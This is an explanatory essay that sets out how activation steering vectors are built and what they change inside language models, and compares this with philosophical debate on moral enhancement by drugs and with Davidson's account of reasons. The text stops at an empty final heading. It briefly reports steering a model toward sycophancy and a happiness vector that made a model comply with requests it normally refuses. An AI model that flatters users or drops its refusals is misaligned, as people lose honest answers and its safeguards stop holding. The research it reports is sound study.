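# Injected concepts and altered dispositions in activation steering

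## What does a steering vector change inside a language model?

Activation steering changes what a large language model writes without retraining it or changing its prompt. While the model runs, an experimenter adds a chosen list of numbers, called the steering vector, to the numbers the model computes internally. Depending on the vector, the model may start to mention weddings, agree with whatever the user says, or answer more cheerfully. Researchers use the method to control models and to study them, since the effect of a known intervention is evidence about what the internal numbers do. The method in its present form dates from 2023.

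Steering also raises a philosophical question about how it changes behaviour. People can change one another's behaviour by giving reasons, or with alcohol or a sedative, which supply no reasons, but steering fits neither case neatly. It acts directly on the model's machinery, as a drug acts on the body, yet the added vector seems to mean something, such as oceans, honesty or the location of the Eiffel Tower. Understanding the question requires knowing exactly what the experimenter adds, and to what.

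### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model writes by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The usual architecture is the transformer, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes in terms that much later work on steering has adopted. The model first replaces each token with a list of numbers, its embedding. Each list then passes through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020). Within each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a small network then works on each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

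Each layer adds its output to the list of numbers it receives rather than replacing it, which matters for steering. The running total, called the residual stream, is the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Each output stays in the total for later layers unless one of them cancels it. An activation is the list of numbers that represents a token at a given layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model from Meta, an activation has 4,096 numbers, according to *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025). In Google's Gemma3-27B it has 5,376, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026).

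A steering vector is a list of numbers the same length as a layer's output, and it is added to the model's running total in the same way. No label marks it as coming from outside the model. To test whether a model can detect the addition anyway, researchers run concept injection experiments, in which they steer with the vector for a word or idea and ask the model whether anything has happened.

### The recipe

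The usual way to get a steering vector is subtraction. In the version that Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLexSteer*, call standard, the experimenter runs the model on a set of prompts that show the target and on a set that lack it, records the activations at one layer, averages each set, and takes the difference:

v = (mean activation on target prompts) − (mean activation on baseline prompts)

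Later, while the model is working on some other prompt, the experimenter adds the vector at the chosen layer:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the activation and α is the strength, which sets how much of the vector is added. A negative α moves the activation in the opposite direction.

Suppose that an activation had only two numbers and that the target concept was the ocean. If the mean activation is (3, 1) on prompts about the ocean and (1, 0) on baseline prompts, subtracting gives v = (2, 1). While the model processes an unrelated text, its activation is (2, 1), and the experimenter adds v at α = 0.5. The new activation is (2, 1) + 0.5 × (2, 1) = (3, 1.5). If the first number is the model's score for the word "ocean", that score has risen from 2 to 3. Models turn scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, so one extra point multiplies the odds of "ocean" against any word whose score hasn't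 changed by e, or about 2.7. If another word's score stayed at 2, the relative probabilities of "ocean" and that word would go from 50% each to 73% and 27%. At α = 1, the score of "ocean" would rise by 2 points, multiplying the odds by e², or about 7.4.

In a real model, the score of a word is a weighted sum over all the numbers in the activation, and single coordinates have no meaning of their own. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, together with the matrices that act on it, without changing the model's behavior. Experimenters also tend to add v at a middle layer, and later layers transform the result in ways that simple addition does not capture. Experimenters therefore find a good layer and strength by trial and error.

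Before 2023, researchers mostly used optimisation to search for each steering vector separately. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, showed that subtracting one prompt's activations from another's could be enough. They subtracted the activations on "Hate" from those on "Love" and added the result to the model's activations as it continued the words "I hate you because". The continuation changed from an insult to a declaration of love. In GPT-2-XL, a small model even then, adding a wedding vector at the best layer raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%. The tokens that gained most in probability were mainly wedding-related words, much as in the toy example.

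A few months later, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) applied related techniques to a much wider range of targets in *Representation Engineering*. They usually used the direction along which the differences between prompts varied most (the first principal component) instead of a difference of means. By the end of the year, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) had moved from a single pair of prompts to averages over hundreds of pairs in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Their best-known vector is for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. When asked about eating only dessert at every meal, the model called it a great idea with the vector added and advised against it with the vector subtracted.

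The method works a little less well than the dessert example suggests. On multiple-choice questions with the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the average probability of the sycophantic answer was 0.63 without steering, 0.60 with the vector added and 0.56 with it subtracted, so adding the vector did not make that answer more likely. The vector for corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction and change, worked far better, raising the corresponding probability from 0.57 to 0.83. Larger multipliers made the generated text worse. Later work has found that steering is generally uneven in this way, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that such results have dampened early optimism.

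### Why a direction can carry meaning

The linear representation hypothesis is the usual explanation for why the difference between two averages can have a meaningful effect on the rest of the network. In its common short form, it holds that networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of possible activations. An old example comes from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "woman" gives roughly the same vector as subtracting the list for "king" from the list for "queen", so adding that vector to the list for "king" gives a result close to the list for "queen".

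*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares an activation to thousands of sliders, which are set as the model processes an input and show how far the activation lies along each direction. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalizes this by writing the activation as a sum of vectors, one for each concept the network is encoding: h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ. In this picture, steering adds one more term, αv, to the sum. A later layer that is sensitive to that direction then receives a larger value than it otherwise would, much as if the concept had come up in the text.

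A direction has meaning, in the modest sense used here, through two connections. Inputs of a certain kind move the activation along it, and moving the activation along it leads to outputs that suit that kind of input. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) complain in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the literature often conflates these connections. A probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, can show that a feature is detectable but not that the model uses it to produce its answer, since activations can contain information that doesn't affect the output. Steering gives evidence about use because researchers change the activation and then observe the output.

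The strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, is false, because language models place the days of the week and the months of the year on a circle. The weak form says only that some features are directions. Lee and colleagues object that nothing could refute it, since a defender can always reply that a feature that fails the test was never one of the "some". They want each claim to name a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. A model trained on records of the board game Othello shows why the choice of feature matters. Linear probes for black and white pieces were only 62–75% accurate, while probes for "my" pieces and "your" pieces reached 99%. The activations encoded the board, but not in the terms the experimenters tried first. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise concludes that the hypothesis is really a family of hypotheses.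 A good "love" vector in one model is therefore poor evidence that a "sarcasm" direction exists in another.

### One formula for oceans, sycophancy and cheerfulness

Researchers have reported linear directions for the gender of nouns, the latitude of cities, the sentiment of film reviews, truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy. Some of these look like things one can think about and others like ways of behaving, but under the linear representation hypothesis they are all simply features.

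Researchers compute vectors for concepts and dispositions in much the same way, by contrasting activations. For "oceans", *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the activation on "Tell me about oceans", at the last token before the answer begins, and subtracts the mean activation on the same request with other words in place of "oceans". For sycophancy, Panickssery and colleagues take the activation on a multiple-choice question that ends with the letter of the sycophantic answer and subtract the activation on the same question with the other letter. For a happy tone, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, contrast texts that call for happy responses with matched texts that do not. They use the same method for "cat", "coffee", "music", flattery, refusal and nonsense. In each case the result is a vector of a few thousand numbers,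 which the experimenter adds to the model's activations as h ← h + αv.

Nothing in that equation marks the ocean vector as material for thought or the cheerful one as a mood. Those labels come from researchers. Zou and colleagues say that adding a happiness vector shifts a model's "moods", and they classify their vector for dogs under "concepts and thoughts". They did distinguish concepts from functions such as lying when they designed their prompts, but they grouped emotion with concepts, and the happiness vector still changed the model's behaviour as well as its tone. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) refers to the "personalities" and "moods" that models appear to have. The researchers' summary of the paper lists evil, politeness, apathy, humour and optimism among the traits for which they extracted a vector, using only a definition of the trait as a starting point. The textbook *Reinforcement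 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a persona vector as the difference in means between two groups of responses, which is the same method used for the ocean vector.

Steering vectors labeled with the same word can come from quite different contrasts. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reprints a list of fifty words commonly used in concept-injection experiments, which includes "sadness" and "peace" alongside "oceans", "denim" and "xylophones". The sadness vector in these experiments comes from a request to talk about sadness, while Zou and colleagues took theirs from short scenarios that describe sad events without using the word. We can't tell from the shared label whether the two vectors are close.

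Even a steering vector for a noun such as "dog" may be partly a readiness to write the word, rather than just a representation of dogs. Ye and colleagues kept the injection method fixed and varied only where they collected the activations. Across three models, the success rate was about 0.20 when they averaged activations over answers that displayed the target, and about 0.48 when they used the last token of a prompt that called for the target, before any answer existed. For "dog", they also built prompts that stop just before the word, such as "Mornings feel easier when I see my". They interpret their results to mean that steering works best with activations from states in which the model is about to produce the target. A further experiment would be needed to separate a readiness to write "dog" from a representation of dogs.

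### When the name and the content come apart

In the toy example, the second number also rose, from 1 to 1.5, because the ocean prompts and the baseline prompts happened to differ there too. Perhaps the ocean prompts were longer or more poetic. The subtraction keeps every average difference between the two sets, but the experimenter names the resulting vector after only the intended one.

Wang and colleagues list length, syntax, shared words, answer format and the framing of the task as common confounds. Careful pairing removes some of them. Panickssery and colleagues kept the question identical within each pair and changed only the answer letter, hoping that everything else would cancel. The letters still have an effect, because activations on "A" always separate from activations on "B". If the sycophantic answer were usually "A", the resulting vector would partly favour the letter.

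A vector meant to improve reasoning can instead make a model favour one answer. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines vectors meant to improve judgements about whether one statement contradicts another or follows from it. On the contradiction items, the models' correct answers were nearly always "contradiction" and their wrong answers "entailment", so the difference between success and failure was mostly a difference between two labels. A vector that might naturally be called "correct reasoning about contradiction" therefore worked as a preference for one answer. When the experimenters used a version extracted by principal components, accuracy on the items where entailment was correct dropped to 44.2%. If they had tested only the contradiction items, the vector would have looked like an aid to reasoning.

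Better prompts cannot fix everything, because the model's own feature directions may overlap. If two directions are not at right angles, moving the activation along one also moves it along the other. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives an example from word embeddings, where "doctor" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "nurse", so changing the gender also changes the profession. The happiness vector of Zou and colleagues had a similar side effect, making the model much more likely to comply with requests it would normally refuse. It is hard to tell from the side effect alone whether the directions overlap or whether the cause is something more like the effect of a good mood on people.

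In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) subtracted activations on safe exchanges from activations on unsafe ones, then decomposed the resulting "unsafe" vector into simpler directions. Some of these related to rejecting requests, since models tend to turn down unsafe ones. Removing those directions changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. Ye and colleagues found that their activations also encoded the chat format and the user's question. When they subtracted activations from a matched prompt with the same ending but no mention of the target, average success in Gemma-2-9B rose to 0.86, compared with 0.60 for ordinary contrast prompts.

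Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that behaviour alone cannot identify a vector v as the model's own representation of politeness, even if adding v reliably makes text more polite. When v is added at a small strength α, the output scores change by approximately αJv, where J is a matrix that records how sensitive each score is to each number in the activation. If the later layers are insensitive to some direction v₀, so that Jv₀ = 0, then v + v₀ has the same effect on the output as v, and so do infinitely many other vectors.

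Their experiments on two small models and five traits support the same conclusion, but they are weaker evidence than the algebra. For sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, a difference-of-means vector and a principal-component vector pointed in partly opposite directions (cosine −0.54), yet the difference between the texts they produced was negligible by convention. That difference could also be small because neither vector had much effect. The algebra does not depend on this result. As long as later layers ignore some directions, "adding v makes the text polite" does not imply "v is what politeness is inside the model".

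We can't tell what the model has received from the formula, the vector's label or a visible change in the text. Adding a vector v to the residual stream might supply content that the model can treat as true or false and reason from, as it would a sentence in its prompt. It might instead shift a standing tendency, so that the model leans towards agreement, cheer or the word "ocean" without being given a reason to. Which of these happens may well differ from one vector to the next.

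## Why are drugs said to change character by bypassing reasons?

Philosophers have argued over a similar contrast in human beings since about 2008, in a debate about moral enhancement, which asks whether people may use drugs or brain stimulation to make themselves or others morally better. Parents and teachers have always tried to make people better, and few object to that in principle. Critics of the newer methods object that a pill can improve conduct without giving the person a reason, meaning a consideration that counts in favor of acting differently and that the person can treat as such.

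### The biased judge

Philosophers disagree about which motives are morally good. Some recognise only moral reasoning, while others stress feelings such as sympathy. Douglas (2011), in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, tries to avoid the dispute by looking for emotions that interfere with all of these motives. He calls them counter-moral emotions, and suggests that racial aversion and impulses to violent aggression might qualify in some people and circumstances. Weakening such an emotion would then improve a person's motives whichever account is right.

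Douglas's main example is James, a district court judge who grew up in a racist environment. James knows that emotional responses from his childhood still bias him. When the defendant is African American, he is more inclined to steer the jurors towards a guilty verdict or to recommend a harsher sentence. A drug would reduce the bias, and Douglas thinks it is morally permissible for James to take it. Douglas doubts many people would want such a drug, and he uses the argument mainly against the popular view that any biomedical enhancement is wrong.

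A drug might reduce James's bias by improving his thinking, so that he recognized that some belief he held about black defendants was false. John Harris, the philosopher to whom Douglas is replying, would not object to that. Harris has long supported enhancement, and he puts drugs that improve thinking in the same category as education and wide reading. He objects to changing emotions directly, which Douglas defines as changing them by any means other than making a person's reasoning or beliefs more accurate. The dispute is therefore about a drug that reduces James's aversion without changing his beliefs.

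### Harris on deliberation and freedom

Harris holds that moral conduct has to come from judgement. In a passage quoted in *Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou*, he writes that anyone who claims to act morally must be ready to give a reasoned defence, and that "I just felt like it" would never be enough. *What Do We Have to Lose?* concludes that, on Harris's view, decisions people made under the influence of certain enhancements would not count as moral decisions, even if the world became less violent as a result.

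That objection fits some drugs better than it fits James's. After taking his drug, James still has to hear the evidence, weigh it and explain his sentence. He could never have cited the aversion in a reasoned defence, so he has lost nothing that Harris's standard requires. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, argue more generally against Harris that effective moral enhancement by biomedical means presupposes moral reasoning and does not undermine it.

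Harris also thinks that direct means take away our freedom. He quotes God's description of human beings in *Paradise Lost* as "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". He argues that being able to act well is worthless without the freedom to act badly, and says he would not want to give up freedom even for survival.

Douglas answers by comparing two interventions. The first gives a person a powerful desire to donate to charity. He allows that this might reduce freedom, since the new "brute desire" could restrict the person's true self. The second weakens the emotional biases that distort a person's reasoning, or the temptation to act against their sincere judgement. Douglas cannot see what freedom this takes away. James, for example, could still decide to sentence unfairly, but he would no longer feel a push towards it. Douglas describes the second intervention as removing a brute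 constraint on the freedom to be moral.

Douglas adds that even when an intervention takes away some freedom to act badly, the benefit may outweigh the loss. For example, a bystander who can stop a murder should do so, even though this restricts the murderer's freedom to do evil.

The comparison between the two interventions is the more useful reply because, if it holds, there need not be any loss to outweigh. But it depends on knowing which emotions are constraints and which belong to the person. This is easy in James's case, because he disowns his aversion. A judge who endorsed his prejudice could take the same drug, with the same effect on that emotion, and find afterwards that something foreign was interfering with his convictions. Douglas's reply therefore works best for people who already want the change.

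### Is the improvement only superficial?

Harris also suspects that direct means would produce only a superficial improvement, in moral conformity but not in moral worth, since they work without engaging our deliberative faculties. Douglas takes up this complaint in *Enhancing moral conformity and enhancing moral worth*. Moral conformity is doing what one has moral reason to do, and moral worth is roughly the credit that the conduct deserves. Someone who returns a lost wallet because a camera is recording them conforms but earns little credit.

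A summary by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies states the objection as two premises: conformity deserves less praise if a person reached it in a way that bypassed deliberation, and the enhancement technologies do bypass deliberation. Douglas argues that Harris is wrong about moral worth. Two of the arguments he considers appeal to the motive of duty and to the causal history of the conduct.

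The argument from duty starts from Kant's view that an act has moral worth when the agent does it because it is right. James seems able to meet this test after taking a drug that reduces his aversion, because he can still sentence fairly out of duty, perhaps more easily than before. The argument from causal history is harder to dismiss. It makes the worth of an act depend partly on how the agent came to be the sort of person who does it. However, small children learn to share through praise and scolding, often before they can follow an explanation, and we do not usually give a generous adult less credit for that upbringing. Anyone who thinks James deserves less credit because the drug is part of his history has to explain why scolding does not reduce credit too.

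Douglas concedes more to the practical worry that direct means might make people worse. Violent aggression is usually bad but has a place in a just war, and sympathy for victims is usually good but can mislead a judge, who has to be impartial. People therefore need fine-tuning, but the available means are imprecise. It isn't obvious how a drug that lowers aggression could make an exception for defending a stranger in the street, as an argument against aggression can.

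### Brain or mind, active or passive

Harris and Douglas both call a change "direct" when it does not come through better thinking. For Focquaert and Schermer (2015), in *Moral Enhancement*, direct means, such as drugs and deep brain stimulation (electrical stimulation through implanted electrodes), change the mind by acting on the brain, while indirect means, such as education and talking therapy, change the brain by acting on the mind. Since both kinds change the brain and the mind, they doubt that the order matters morally in itself. They think it matters only because direct means are more likely to be passive.

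An active intervention works only if the person makes some psychological or behavioural effort, while a passive one works without it. Someone who has cognitive behavioural therapy for anger has to practise it, can see the changes coming, and can stop if she begins to miss her spontaneity. Electrodes stop the tremor of a patient with Parkinson's disease without any effort on his part. Focquaert and Schermer conclude that passive interventions carry a greater risk to autonomy and identity. They would still allow such interventions with informed consent and counselling, and they agree with the legal scholars Bublitz and Merkel that respect for persons rules out direct interventions without consent.

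In a comment on the paper, Gaus (2015), in *Active participation in one's own moral enhancement*, argues that this protection is weaker than it looks. People can refuse to take part in an intervention only if they know about it. If taking part doesn't require that knowledge, a child listening to a story with a moral is an active participant, but she can't decline to be improved because she doesn't know anyone is trying to improve her. If it does require that knowledge, most ordinary moral education is passive, and so is most learning from role models. Gaus also doubts that gradual change is safer, because a person who decides week by week does so with a mind that the earlier weeks have already altered, while someone who decides on the whole treatment in advance can be sure that it didn't influence the decision.

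In their reply, Focquaert and Schermer accept the demanding definition, which requires active participants to be aware of what they are doing. They argue that effective moral education is not passive, because nobody gets better at moral reasoning without paying attention. That seems right about reasoning, but it leaves out much of what children pick up from praise, scolding and imitation. The distinction between active and passive still holds despite Gaus's criticism, but it does not cleanly separate drugs from traditional upbringing.

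### Schaefer on dissent

Schaefer (2015), in *Direct vs. Indirect Moral Enhancement*, gives "direct" and "indirect" yet another meaning, based on the enhancer's aim. An enhancement is direct if its designer wants to bring people's beliefs, motives or actions into line with what the designer thinks is right, and indirect if the designer wants people to become more reliable at reaching the right answers, whatever those are. On this definition, school lessons that instil a particular moral view are direct, and a drug that improved people's logic would be indirect. Focquaert and Schermer would call the lessons indirect and the drug direct.

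Schaefer argues against large programmes of direct enhancement, drawing much of his case from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. The people who run such a programme may be wrong about morality, and a society finds its moral mistakes partly through dissent. Strengthening some motives weakens the contrary ones, at least relatively, so fewer people are left to object. Choosing uncontroversial traits doesn't solve the problem. Almost everyone favours altruism and justice, but the enhancer also has to decide how much altruism morality demands and what justice consists in, and people disagree about both.

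This argument is more about uniformity than bypassing. Schaefer applies it to school curricula and propaganda as well as to drugs. He also allows for individuals who want to enhance themselves to overcome weakness of will, which is close to what James is doing.

Another of his arguments does concern bypassing. He values people reaching their moral views by reasoning, and he fears that under direct enhancement they would hold a view only because the enhancer had chosen it. Earp, Douglas and Savulescu (2017), in *Moral Neuroenhancement*, are not convinced that this would be worse than existing moral education, which often instils values in children before anyone explains them. They agree that nobody should pursue an enhancement that impairs the ability to deliberate. They would rather help people control their empathy, feeling or suppressing it as the situation requires, than simply increase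 it.

### What citalopram did to moral judgement

The drugs discussed so far have been mostly imaginary, but Crockett and colleagues (2010), in *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion*, tested a real one. They used citalopram, a common antidepressant that prolongs the action of serotonin, one of the brain's chemical messengers. According to a summary by NEJM, 24 healthy volunteers each took citalopram, a placebo and atomoxetine, a drug that acts on a different messenger, on separate occasions. The study was double-blind, so neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew who was taking what. Including atomoxetine helped to show whether any effect was specific to serotonin.

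The volunteers judged dilemmas in which harming one person would save many others. In *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior*, Siegel and Crockett (2013) illustrate the two main types with a runaway trolley about to kill five workers. In the impersonal version, flipping a switch sends the trolley down another track, where it kills one worker. In the personal version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. One person dies and five survive in both versions, but people are much less willing to approve of pushing the man.

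Volunteers on citalopram were less likely to endorse harming one person to save many than on atomoxetine or the placebo. The effect appeared only in personal dilemmas, and almost entirely among volunteers who scored high on an empathy questionnaire. The empathy finding is less certain than the main one because dividing 24 people by score leaves two small groups.

The drug gave the volunteers no argument against pushing the man, but it could still have affected the reasons they already had. It might have made them overlook a reason, so that saving five people no longer seemed to count in favour of the act, or it might have changed how much a reason weighed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that saving five lives counts +4 for a volunteer, pushing a man counts −3 and flipping a switch counts −1. She approves of both acts, with totals of +1 for pushing and +3 for the switch. If citalopram makes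 vivid harm weigh more, so that pushing counts −5, her total for pushing falls to −1 and she rejects it, but she still approves of the switch. If the drug instead made her overlook the five lives, she would lose the +4 and reject both. The volunteers' judgements shifted in the personal dilemmas but not in the impersonal ones, which fits a change of weight.

The volunteers' behaviour in a bargaining game supports the same conclusion. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts the offer or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. People typically reject offers below about 30% of the total. On citalopram, people rejected fewer unfair offers, and Siegel and Crockett report that changes in mood or in how fair the offers seemed could not explain this. The players could apparently still see that an offer was unfair, but the unfairness had less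 influence on what they did. The later paper *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015) also describes serotonin as affecting how people value harm.

Siegel and Crockett also discuss the possibility that the drug changed something more primitive than the weight of a reason. Unpleasant descriptions may trigger a reflex to withdraw. Most experimenters ask whether it is permissible to harm the one person, so someone who recoils will tend to answer "no". Siegel and Crockett cite an experiment by Pastötter and colleagues in which negative emotions made people more likely to answer "no" both to that question and to whether *not* harming the person was permissible, even though "no" to the second question favours doing the harm. If citalopram strengthens the same reflex, the volunteers did not come to think that harm mattered more.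 Asking people on the drug both questions would help to settle whether it does.

These judgements are limited evidence of how people would act. Harris and Chan have suggested that more serotonin could be morally harmful, citing Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who overcame a terrorist on Flight 253. They ask whether he would have acted if he had been averse to harming others. *Normal Human Variation* replies that the evidence on citalopram comes from hypothetical dilemmas about harming innocent people, which often have no agreed answer. The other passengers held back because they were afraid, not because they thought it wrong to stop the terrorist.

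### Three things that "bypassing" can mean

Whether citalopram bypassed the volunteers' reasons depends on what "bypass" means, and the word has at least three meanings in the debate. None of these authors separates the meanings in the way that follows, so the division is this report's own analysis of their arguments.

A change may bypass reasons *at entry*, meaning that the agent is given no reason for it. Shaw (2015) uses this sense in *Comment on "Do Means Matter Morally?"* when she objects that direct means work "without giving the person reasons to change". Harris relies on it when he prefers deliberative methods, as do Focquaert and Schermer when they worry about passive recipients. Gaus argues that traditional upbringing often bypasses reasons at entry too. Schaefer says that the effects of biological enhancement initially "bypass and subvert conscious processing", although he thinks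 that a person who knows about the intervention could try to compensate.

Douglas accepts that the enhancements he defends bypass reasons when they first take effect, but denies that this makes them wrong. He gives the example of a serial philanderer who avoids places where he is tempted. Staying away doesn't correct any error in his thinking, but few would blame him for it. Shaw herself points out that a natural fall in hormone levels can make risks less attractive without making anyone less autonomous. She thinks it is disrespectful to lower another person's hormone levels on purpose without their consent.

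A change may also bypass reasons *in its target*, because the state it acts on has no content. General irritability, for example, is not about anything in particular, so there is nothing for a reason to correct. Harris doubts that direct means would work on racial aversion because he thinks it is unlikely to be a brute reaction of this kind, like the one people may have to spiders. He argues that it probably rests on false beliefs, for which the obvious remedy is education.

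Douglas replies that some racial aversion may be much closer to a brute reaction than Harris supposes, citing evidence that implicit bias does not correlate with stereotyped beliefs. He also argues that a drug could work even if Harris were right about the aversion's content. Painkillers relieve pain without removing its cause, and gradual exposure can reduce a fear of spiders without correcting any false belief about their venom. If so, a drug can bypass reasons even when the attitude it changes has content. Schaefer goes further than Harris, arguing that intuitions and emotions can supply the premises from which people reason, so altering them interferes with reasoning even if every later step remains sound.

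Shaw uses subliminal messages to show that a means of changing someone can have content without giving her a reason to change. A subliminal message works only if the recipient grasps some concepts, at least unconsciously, but it gives her no good reason to change. Altering her neurotransmitters does not require her to grasp anything. Most drugs work more like this, while a steering vector for a concept may be closer to the subliminal message.

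Finally, a change may bypass reasons *in its result*, by leaving the agent in a state that no longer responds to them. Harris's fear for the freedom to fall is about such a result, since it concerns what the enhanced person could still choose. Schaefer similarly worries that enhancers would have "rigged the game", so that people might go through the motions of reasoning but the outcome would already be fixed. Focquaert and Schermer's definition of moral enhancement requires responsiveness to reasons. Making psychopaths more fearful might improve their behaviour without improving their understanding of right and wrong, and Focquaert and Schermer would call that behaviour control.

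In one reported case, a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease became euphoric and disinhibited after surgery for deep brain stimulation. He spent huge amounts of his savings on clothes and parties, and took out several mortgages to buy houses. While the stimulation was on, he denied that anything about him had changed. When doctors turned it off, his movement problems returned, but he admitted that his judgement had been impaired. His doctors could still offer him reasons during the stimulation, but he was in no state to use them.

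The three kinds of bypassing do not have to occur together. James's drug bypasses reasons at entry, but if it works as Douglas hopes, it makes him more responsive to the evidence in his courtroom. A recruit to a cult, by contrast, may accept a series of arguments and end up unable to take any criticism seriously. Citalopram plainly bypassed the volunteers' reasons at entry. It is less clear whether its target was also something that bypasses reasons, because an aversion to pushing a man off a bridge seems to be about something, while a withdrawal reflex may not be. As for the result, the volunteers still distinguished between pushing a man and flipping a switch, so their judgements remained sensitive to some features of the case, but we can't tell from their verdicts on the dilemmas whether a good argument would still have changed their minds.

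## What distinguishes a thought or a reason from a mood or a drive?

Citalopram may have changed an attitude with content, or only a reflex. The difference matters because people can reason from some mental states but not others. Concepts, thoughts, reasons and dispositions are easy to confuse.

### From "ocean" to a reason

A concept is a representation of a kind of thing. Someone with the concept of an ocean can recognise and imagine oceans, but the concept alone is neither true nor false, and nothing follows from it. Mendelovici (2013), in *Intentionalism about moods*, similarly says that the idea of a cat can occur to a person who isn't thinking that anything is a cat, or any other proposition about cats. Philosophers disagree about what such an idea represents, which might be a typical cat, a set of remembered cats or even the word "cat", but on most theories it makes no claim. The exception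 is a theory on which the concept represents everything a person believes about cats, which Mendelovici considers implausible.

A thought makes a claim, which can be true or false and can serve as a premise. For example, "the ocean is rising" and "this house stands just above the water" together support the conclusion that the house may flood. The concept "ocean" makes no claim, so injecting it into a language model is not yet injecting a thought, though it might prompt one. If a friend says "ocean" to a woman planning a holiday, she may decide to go to the coast. The word gives her no new information, but it draws her attention to her own beliefs about beaches and her wish to swim, and these lead her to the decision.

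A thought is a reason only if it counts for an act or a belief in a way that the agent can recognise. The rising ocean is a reason not to buy the house if you want to live there for fifty years, but perhaps not if you want it for one summer.

A disposition is a lasting tendency to respond in certain ways across many situations. A retired sailor who turns every conversation to the sea has one, even if his neighbours share all his opinions about it. A drive is a disposition that pushes towards a kind of act or goal. A mood, as the word is used here, is an emotional disposition that affects responses to many subjects and has no definite object, though philosophers disagree about whether moods are really like that.

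### Davidson on reasons and causes

Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001) opens with a 1963 essay that still shapes discussion of acting for a reason. On Davidson's account, a person who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" towards acts of a certain kind and believes that what they are doing is an act of that kind. Pro attitudes include desires, moral views and passing urges. Davidson calls the attitude and belief together the primary reason.

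Suppose a man flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light. Without knowing it, he also alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson treats this as one action with several descriptions, and the man's reason explains it only under some of them. He had a reason to flip the switch but none to alert a prowler. Explaining an act by a reason therefore depends on the content of the agent's attitudes, meaning what he wanted and believed.

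The reason need not be a good one. A traveller who wants to go to London, England, may board a plane marked "London" that is going to London, Ontario. His belief that the plane will take him to England is false, but it still explains why he boarded. Davidson even allows that a man might have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint without ever thinking it worth doing.

The paint drinker shows that Davidson's notion of a reason is looser than the one above. A drive can be half of a primary reason, since Davidson counts urges as pro attitudes. If a drug gave someone the "brute desire" to donate that Douglas imagines, she would give money for a reason in Davidson's sense. But nobody would have given her a consideration in favour of donating, and she might not see one.

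Davidson argued that a person acts for a reason only if he acts *because* he has it, and that this "because" is causal. When he wrote the essay, many philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein denied that reasons are causes. They held that a reason explains an act by placing it in a familiar pattern. For example, we understand why a driver raises his arm near a turning once we learn that he is signalling. Davidson replied that this is not enough, because a person can have a reason for an act and perform it without acting for that reason. The driver might know he ought to signal but raise his arm only to wave to a friend.

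### The climber

A reason can cause an act without the agent acting for that reason. In a 1973 essay, Davidson imagines a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The belief and desire so unnerve him that his hold loosens. He has a primary reason for letting go, and it causes his hand to open, but he doesn't let go intentionally. The philosopher Bill Brewer uses the case to show that an explanation can cite a cause that would also make the act rational, even though the agent didn't act for that reason.

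Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Such chains can also run outside the agent. In an example by Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. David Armstrong proposed to exclude such cases by requiring events to follow, at least roughly, the course of the agent's practical reasoning, which in this example did not include the pigs.

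Davidson was unsure whether this would deal with the pigs, and he thought the climber's case was insurmountable, because there the causal chain goes wrong between the thought and the movement. It doesn't help to add that the belief and the desire must first make the climber want to loosen his hold, because one can still ask how they caused that want and how it caused his hand to open. Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way for attitudes to cause an action.

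*Affect Without Object* (Price, 2006) gives a less dramatic example. Annie agrees to Bill's request for a pay rise because she has just noticed a large spider coming towards her. We need to know what she noticed to understand this explanation, but the spider was not her reason for paying Bill more. The poor fit between the spider and the pay rise makes it obvious that something other than reasoning led her to agree. An observer would find this harder to detect in the climber's case, because his thought is a reason for exactly what his hand does.

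An effect can therefore fit a thought's content even when that content did not work as a reason. This matters for activation steering, where researchers often judge a vector by whether the output fits its label. Changing the content can reveal more. Suppose the climber had instead had the equally frightening thought that his own life depended on keeping hold of the rope. That is a reason to grip harder, but if fear was opening his hand, it would probably have opened anyway, whereas a climber who let go deliberately in the original case would have held on in this one.

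### Are moods about anything?

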